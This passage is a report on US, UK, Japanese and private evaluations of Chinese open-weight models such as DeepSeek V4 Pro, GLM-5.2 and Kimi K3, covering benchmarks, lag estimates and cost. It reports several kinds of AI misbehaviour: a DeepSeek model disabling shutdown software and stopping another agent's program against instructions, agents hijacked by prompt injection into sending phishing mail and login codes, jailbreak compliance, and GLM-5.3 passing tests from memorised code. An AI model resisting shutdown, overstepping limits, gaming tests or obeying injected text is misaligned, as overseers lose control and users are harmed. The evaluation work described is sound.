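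It is also unclear whether Google tested its 2026 Gemma models this way, or whether Nvidia did so with its Nemotron models. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's first Gemma report, from 2024, as an example of a developer measuring refusals in the released version. Few developers appear to have followed OpenAI by April 2026, judging by the surveys by Casper and colleagues and by Paskov and colleagues. Meta named no outside reviewer or tester when it announced Muse Spark Open in October 2026.

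## DeepSeek: US government evaluations after release

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, China, publishes the weights of its main models. CAISI downloads the weights after their release and runs its tests on servers it controls. It has published two evaluations of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025 and May 2026.

| Model | Weights released | CAISI's findings published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
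| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 |
| V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 |

The policy analyst Tim Fist told a House committee in April 2025 that when R1 came out, officials in Washington had only DeepSeek's own analysis of what it could do. He wanted the government to have a team that could assess foreign models quickly and predict the capabilities of unreleased ones from published research, code and other signals. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI part of that job, directing it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results.

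### The evaluation of September 2025

CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation covers three models, all of which DeepSeek has since replaced. CAISI compared them with three closed American models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4) and with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance.

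CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself rather than use the company's online service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). CAISI's results therefore describe the model that people download, without any filters that DeepSeek's service might add.

CAISI reprinted eight of the performance scores that December, when it evaluated a model from Moonshot, another Chinese developer. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

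| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
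| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

The best American model beat V3.1 on all eight tests. The difference was 30 points or more on the two cyber tests, 12 on SWE-Bench Verified and about one on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek was improving fast, though. V3.1 came out seven months after R1 and solved more than twice as many of the Cybench and SWE-Bench tasks.

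V3.1 also beat gpt-oss on every test in the table except the two on cybersecurity. A company that wanted to run a model on its own machines in September 2025 might well have seen these results as a reason to choose DeepSeek. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in CAISI's press release that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI reported that one American model was 35% cheaper on average than V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5-mini. DeepSeek's list prices were low, but CAISI measured the cost of finishing the tasks, including retries and calls to software tools, as Ticong reports. CAISI matched the models by performance, not size, according to iHLS.

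### Security and politics in the 2025 results

CAISI tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent through prompt injection. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. Ticong reports one of the underlying results, that R1 tried to send out two-factor authentication codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

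R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak. The American models complied with 8%.

The hijacking result is the more useful of the two for an open-weight model, because people who want to misuse the model can remove its refusals anyway. Hijacking harms ordinary users who run the model as DeepSeek published it. A company that learned of this weakness in September 2025 could still limit what its agents were allowed to do.

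CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Ticong reports that V3.1 followed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. By December CAISI was using a larger set of questions, and R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese. CAISI warned against comparing those scores with the September ones.

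By the time CAISI published its results on 30 September, the models were in wide use. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. V3.1 had handled 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison had handled in its first month. DeepSeek had released an experimental successor, V3.2-Exp, the day before CAISI published, so the evaluation did not cover its newest model.

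### The evaluation of V4 Pro

CAISI was much faster with V4 Pro, publishing its results a week after DeepSeek released the weights. Until then, the public had to rely mainly on DeepSeek's own scores. CAISI (2026) called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was roughly as capable as GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier.

It used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were not public: ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly private, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting command-line programs in a different programming language. The scores are again percentages.

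| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (not public) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | 79 | 63 | No score | 46 |
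| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| | Overall score, in points | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, including the longest reasoning. A badly configured model can look weaker than it is, so CAISI first checked that it could reproduce the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond. It gave every model the same agent software and token budget.

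The published evaluation covers only capability and cost. It has no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or political narratives, and mentions no test of V4 Pro after fine-tuning. CAISI was faster this time, but a company choosing a model in May 2026 could not tell from the evaluation whether DeepSeek had fixed the previous year's weaknesses.

### How test scores become a lag in months

CAISI calculates the overall score with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. An exam result depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and the theory estimates the two together. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

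p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of the five domains, and converted the abilities to points. On this scale a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving any task by ten, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report that uses the same method. For a smaller or larger lead:

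odds multiplier = 10^(lead in points / 400)

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead, so its odds on the same task are 10^(199/400), or about 3.1 to 1. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead, so its odds are about 14 to 1.

| Model | Lead over V4 Pro | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | −51 | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |
| V4 Pro | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
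| Opus 4.6 | 199 | 3.1 to 1 | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 460 | 14 to 1 | 93% |

CAISI converts the gap in points to a lag in months by plotting the scores of the leading American and Chinese models against their release dates and fitting a line to each group. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which shows how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have now reached. V4 Pro scored 800, similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

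These figures also give a rough idea of how precise the estimate is. If the best American score rose from about 800 to 1260 in eight months, it rose by nearly 60 points a month. CAISI puts the statistical uncertainty in V4 Pro's score at 28 points either way, or about half a month's progress at that rate. Uncertainty about GPT-5's score and the fitted lines would add to that.

The choice of benchmarks affects the answer much more. V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6, a model about two months older, on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and came within five points on GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified. It fell well behind on only three tests, by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Most of the gap comes from these three tests. Outsiders cannot run two of them, and on the other CAISI tried only some of the tasks and estimated the rest statistically.

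A single ability score also works best when models have the same strengths and weaknesses, and V4 Pro's differ from those of other models. It could be two months behind in mathematics and a year behind in hacking, and the average would describe neither. By July 2026 CAISI had begun to calculate a separate score for cyber capabilities, which is more useful to someone worried about attacks.

### Cost

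CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

The range is wide partly because DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input but less for output and for input the system had already processed. DeepSeek's price for a million tokens of new input was $1.74, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. Its price for already processed input was $0.0145 per million tokens, about a fifth of OpenAI's, and its price for output was $3.48, compared with $4.50. DeepSeek's prices therefore favor agents that repeatedly send the same long document.

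CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so its cost figures leave out money spent on failed attempts. The figures are also based on the prices of DeepSeek's own service. A company that downloads the weights pays for hardware instead, which may cost more or less.

### Objections to CAISI's methods

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, about six months ahead of where CAISI placed it. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, DeepSeek reported 93.5 for V4 Pro and 88.8 for Opus 4.6, according to Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again*. But DeepSeek also reported weaker recall of facts, and its engineers, who use V4 Pro for programming, still saw a gap between it and Opus 4.6 in thinking mode, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*.

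DeepSeek's and CAISI's scores may both be accurate. CAISI reproduced the one DeepSeek result it checked, and found V4 Pro weaker mainly on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. DeepSeek had a reason to report the tests on which its model did well. CAISI could also be suspected of choosing tests to suit its conclusions. It says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, which is a good answer to that suspicion, but outsiders cannot verify it.

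In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford calls the 2025 evaluation a political "hit piece" and objects that nobody can reproduce results from private benchmarks. Hartford publishes AI models that don't refuse requests, so he has a stake in how people regard open weights, but his objection is serious. CAISI uses private tests because developers may have trained their models on public ones, deliberately or by accident, which would make the models look more capable than they are.

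That justifies keeping the questions secret, but it doesn't require withholding everything else. When CAISI published the V4 Pro results, it had described PortBench in one sentence and promised more later. A fuller description and a few retired questions would let outsiders judge whether the test measures anything important. The objection is weaker for ARC-AGI-2, which an outside foundation wrote, and for the other seven benchmarks in the V4 evaluation, which anyone with the hardware can run on the same weights.

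Hartford also argues that because CAISI did not include Meta's Llama or Mistral's models, it could not tell whether DeepSeek's weaknesses were peculiar to DeepSeek or common to open models. He overlooks gpt-oss, an American open-weight model that was in the comparison. But one such model is too few to settle the question, and the headline security figures combine the American models, so they don't show how gpt-oss did. His objection holds for the claims about security, though it has less force for the claims about capability, where CAISI published a separate score for each model.

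He also wanted a comparison with early American models such as GPT-3, which would have been historically interesting but of little use to anyone choosing a model in 2025. His complaint that CAISI looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias is stronger. The "four times" figure measures agreement with one government's narratives and does not show that DeepSeek's models are more slanted overall.

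Hartford's other main criticism is that CAISI confused DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with the weights, which send no data when people run them on their own computers. But CAISI tested the weights, so its scores do not depend on the app. Hartford is right that CAISI reported no backdoor or spyware in the weights. He leaves hijacking out of his list of the evaluation's findings, however, and running the model locally does not prevent it, because the attack arrives in an email or web page that the agent reads.

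The V4 evaluation drew a different objection. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, and notes that the index published by Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one. This challenges the trend more than the size of the gap, because CAISI wrote only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, which is compatible with a constant gap. Few Chinese models have set a new national record, so one strong release could considerably change the slope of the Chinese trend line. The May 2026 chart had error bars for the models but no margin of error for the trend lines, so readers had little reason to trust that the gap was widening. CAISI had added a margin of error for the trend lines by July.

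The Decoder also suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. There is some basis for this, since NIST says the centre's duties include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. Lutnick's statement also went well beyond the evidence. MeriTalk reported that CAISI described the 2025 results as preliminary, acknowledged methodological limitations in its measurements, and said that including a model was not a claim that it was better than any other.

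CAISI has published some results that favor DeepSeek, which suggests that its figures are not propaganda. It reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its nearest American competitor, and published a table in which V3.1 beats gpt-oss on most tests. CAISI's interest in the outcome is more likely to affect which results it publishes. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out Trump's executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It nevertheless published assessments of Chinese models later that year. If CAISI publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but keeps its findings on unreleased American ones private, readers will get a lopsided picture even if every figure is correct.

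### What other evaluators found

METR tested R1 nearly seven months before CAISI published anything about the model. METR had no affiliation with DeepSeek and used a copy of R1 on another company's servers. According to METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), R1 did slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview on METR's tests of autonomy and was at about the level of the best models of September 2024. METR found no significant evidence of autonomous capabilities beyond those of existing models.

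R1 was thus about four months behind the frontier when DeepSeek released it, at least on these tests. CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro is twice as long, but METR and CAISI measured different things, so the two figures do not show that DeepSeek fell further behind between the two releases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may measure a public model late or skip it because its capacity is limited.

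Other organisations have tested what CAISI left out of its V4 evaluation. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that attackers could get past V4 Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time with almost no loss in the model's ability. V4 Pro therefore seems about as easy to jailbreak as R1-0528, though the tests differed.

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation, published one of the few public safety assessments of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Fangcun ran 34 tests on agents built with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and found them safer in several respects than agents built with earlier V4 models. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow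 the shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere with it.

Fangcun had no special access either. It used the public API and took no money or free computing from DeepSeek. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, as Muse Spark had in Apollo's tests.

Researchers have also used DeepSeek's openness to study whether its political bias spreads. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek's V4 Flash. V4 Flash's output claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China, while the new model's output stated that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in such camps, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT sells customised models, though it says none of those it ships to customers use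 Chinese models. Its result suggests that companies can build on a Chinese model without inheriting all of its censorship.

### What followed from the findings

No government is known to have banned official purchases of DeepSeek because of either CAISI evaluation. By the spring of 2025, months before CAISI published either evaluation, several countries had restricted the DeepSeek app, mainly because it sent users' data to China, a risk that CAISI did not test for.

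The 2025 evaluation led to warnings, starting with Lutnick's, and gave advocates of a tougher China policy some new material. *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, noted that DeepSeek was nearly level with American models in science and mathematics and concluded that the United States should widen its export controls on chip technology and enforce them better. Lutnick had used the same results to show that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

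In July 2026 the Trump administration was still debating what to do about Chinese open-weight models, according to Semafor. Some officials feared that the models contained hidden backdoors, though nobody has produced solid evidence of any. The strongest official action against DeepSeek since then came in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. The advisory, which PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026) quotes at length, was unrelated to CAISI's tests. It recommended ways for organisations to limit the copying.

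This does not seem to have deterred users. Fangcun reports that the version of V4.1 Flash that DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026 was the most used model on OpenRouter the following week, processing about 33.6 trillion tokens.

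## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: faster testing of Chinese models in 2026

After DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI next tested models from two Beijing companies. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI tested the model after its release, as it had done with DeepSeek's. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published joint findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July. This is the only known case of a government publishing test results for a Chinese open-weight model before the public could download it.

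### GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. The report gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI must have published it at least a month after the release. The administration's instruction in June to stop publishing assessments may explain the delay.

Private companies were quicker to test GLM-5.2. On 25 June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. Both found the model about level with leading American models, one at investigating security incidents and the other at discovering vulnerabilities. CAISI's results were less favourable, partly because it tested a harder skill, turning a known vulnerability into a working attack.

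CAISI again ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. It used a compressed version, with 8 bits for each weight instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. To check that neither the compression nor the settings had weakened the model, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores. It also used a prompt Z.ai had published for mathematics problems, and GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. An evaluator who has no contact with the developer has to find such details in public documentation and may miss some.

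Two of the nine capability tests measured hacking. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones it reaches. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes on the target. The other test, CTF-Archive, is CAISI's own set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. The table shows percentage scores.

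| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | No score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
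| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Every model scored 95% or more on the three remaining tests, all in mathematics, so those tests did little to distinguish the models. CAISI switched off the external filters on the American models to keep refusals from lowering their scores.

CAISI scored GLM-5.2 with the same method it used for DeepSeek. It judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber capability to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the American frontier overall and four months behind in cyber capability. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

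Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI rated it lower because of PortBench, its private programming test. In CAISI's earlier DeepSeek evaluation, Opus 4.6 scored 60% on PortBench and 79% on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public. GLM-5.2 was about four points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test but 18 behind on the private one. Without seeing PortBench, outsiders cannot tell whether the gap is larger there because Z.ai trained the model on material resembling the public test or because PortBench requires a skill that GLM-5.2 lacks.

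UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also published in mid-July, used different tests and reached a similar estimate, a lag of four to seven months. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On a long simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

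UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so open models were catching up. It made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

### Refusals and hijacking

Z.ai published no results on hacking, safeguards or hijacking, so users had to rely on outside testing. To test for hijacking, CAISI had GLM-5.2 work as an office assistant with simulated emails, calendars and documents, some of which contained prompt injections. The model resisted all 31 publicly available attacks that CAISI tried. When an automated system devised new ones, it resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. This ranking is tentative because the automated test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, but a company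 choosing an open model for office work could still use these results.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on wording, and an attacker could avoid them by leaving out the malicious purpose. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of 10 ExploitBench tasks, in which it built attacks step by step without a stated malicious purpose.

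GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The published results therefore don't show how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

CAISI had the weights but did not test an "abliterated" version, in which the weights are edited to suppress refusals. This probably made little difference for hacking, because the model already attempted the tasks. An abliterated version would have been more useful for testing biology.

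More training could change the hacking results much further. In August Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 with more training. Z.ai reported that the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Few attackers could afford training on that scale, but a government could, and it could have started from the GLM-5.2 weights in June. CAISI's tests of the released model did not show that so much improvement was possible.

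### Kimi K3

CAISI had already evaluated a Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which was released in November 2025. That evaluation, published by NIST, covered hacking, software, science and mathematics, and found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI's joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with UK AISI covered only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results and mentions no help from Moonshot.

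The institutes used ExploitBench and "The Last Ones", the same network attack UK AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. The attacker starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The 76% in the table comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
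|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3's 32% score came entirely from partial progress. It could reach and trigger flaws in the browser engine, but it never turned one into an attack that took over the target.

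The institutes described Kimi K3 as significantly below the most recent frontier models, and it was 44 points behind them on ExploitBench. It was much closer to slightly older models, with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 only about six and nine points above it in CAISI's earlier figures. This comparison is rough because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24.4% in the joint one, a difference the institutes do not explain. Ordinary users could use Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 only with filters switched on, but they would soon be able to run Kimi K3 without any.

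One complete network attack in ten attempts leaves a lot of uncertainty. By the usual 95% standard, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Attackers can also try more than once. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Ten attempts would not cost much either. UK AISI estimated that a full run of the same attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, though Kimi K3's price may differ. But failed attempts on a real network could alert its defenders. The simulation has none, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains a route its designers put there for the attacker to find. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and directed it to do so.

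Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than at general tasks. The Decoder suggests this is because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's Fable model, as the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused the company of doing. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about how to attack software. This explanation is speculative and relies on an accusation. If it is right, the weakness came from missing training data, and a developer could fix it by training the model on hacking directly, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 the following month.

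### What the hosted service cost the testers

The institutes say they ran a "selective set" of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but they give no further details. One likely reason is that they wanted to keep their test questions secret. A developer that hosts its own model can read the requests sent to it, so it could train its next model on an evaluator's private questions. CAISI had avoided this risk with GLM-5.2 by not using Z.ai's API. ExploitBench is already public, but the institutes say they also used private tests on Kimi K3, so they either accepted some exposure or found a way to limit it.

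Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores came from a wider range of tasks, so the institutes gave Kimi K3's score a larger margin of error. That only partly solves the problem, because ExploitBench's 41 tasks are about one browser component and don't measure skill at cryptography or attacking websites. UK AISI has tests for those skills and planned to run them once the weights were public.

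Without the weights, the institutes also could not fine-tune Kimi K3, remove its refusals, or confirm that Moonshot would publish exactly the version it was serving.

A hosted test can still show that an open-weight model will attempt cyberattack tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the simulated network. A model that attempts these tasks through its developer's service will almost certainly attempt them on a user's machine.

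### Four days before the weights

When the institutes published their findings, Moonshot could still have postponed releasing the weights, trained the model to refuse more hacking tasks, or kept the model as a hosted service. The institutes had no authority to require any of this, and Moonshot had little reason to do it, because their main finding was that the model was well behind the best American ones. Extra refusal training would also have been easy to undo.

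Governments would have found it hard to act on an alarming result. They would have had four days to persuade Moonshot, a Chinese company, to change its plans, using preliminary results from two tests. They could have warned software maintainers and the operators of important networks without Moonshot's cooperation. Few organisations can repair their systems in four days, but a warning would have let them start deciding sooner what to repair first.

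Moonshot went ahead with the release and had published the weights by 30 July, judging by Callahan (2026), *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*, so any delay lasted no more than three days. Its custom licence lets other companies run the model on their own equipment, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. No public evidence suggests that the assessment affected the release.

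The institutes updated their assessment on 12 August without listing the changes. The main results match those The Decoder reported in July. The updated text still describes the weight release as a future event and still gives the hosting setup as the reason testing was limited, so the institutes evidently did not add results from the downloaded model.

UK AISI had said it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were available. By 25 November, the list of posts on its website included no such assessment, and no fuller one from CAISI is known. UK AISI may have run the tests without publishing them, as it did with open models in 2025. In one of its own cyber evaluations, AI agents had also taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and the institute later tightened the security of its testing. This may have left less time for Kimi K3.

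### Testing after the American exemption

After the American exemption for open-weight models in August 2026, CAISI continued to test Chinese models once they were released, starting with GLM-5.3.

Z.ai held back this model's weights for two weeks after the hosted release. It did so because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During those two weeks, CAISI and UK AISI could have tested the hosted version, as they had with Kimi K3. If they did, they published nothing before the weights came out.

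| Model | First public release | Weights available | Government findings published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 16 June | Mid-July (CAISI and UK AISI), about a month after the weights |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | By 30 July (planned for 27 July) | 23 July (joint), four days before the planned date |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Late August | 17 September (CAISI), about three weeks after the weights; 30 October (Japan), about two months after |

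CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI had found the same lag in hacking for GLM-5.2, but American systems had improved in the meantime, so GLM-5.3 was considerably more dangerous than its predecessor.

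Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, also tested GLM-5.3. It found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This roughly agrees with Z.ai's own figures.

Private tests suggest that the July findings on Kimi K3 quickly went out of date. Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for its own Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In July, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 had produced a complete attack on any of the 41 tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may have used a different setup, but its results are broadly consistent with the Japanese results and Z.ai's own. Anthropic also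 made an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 and found that it refused less but could still do most ordinary tasks. CAISI had not run this kind of test on GLM-5.2.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3's published weights on 13 simulated attacks. The model completed three at least once and refused none. Irregular also found a problem with a common kind of test in which a model looks for flaws that evaluators have planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had used its memory of the original code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorized the original can spot what has changed without understanding the flaw. ExploitBench is less vulnerable to this because it gives every model the patch, although models may still have memorized published attacks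 on the same flaws. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorization doesn't necessarily make Chinese models look better than American ones.

In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited CAISI's result and argued that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to lag by six months in areas such as cybersecurity. UK AISI's July estimate of four to seven months had already cast doubt on that assumption.

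According to Huxiu's Chinese translation, *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security, calls for the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The assessment would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. CAISI's fastest assessments took a week. The published results for V4 Pro and Kimi K3 did not include hijacking, and the GLM-5.2 assessment, which did, took 22 days. A three-day deadline would probably produce a few automated scores, with fuller results to follow. If the 72 hours ran from the hosted release, the scores for a model like Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 could come out more than a week before the weights.

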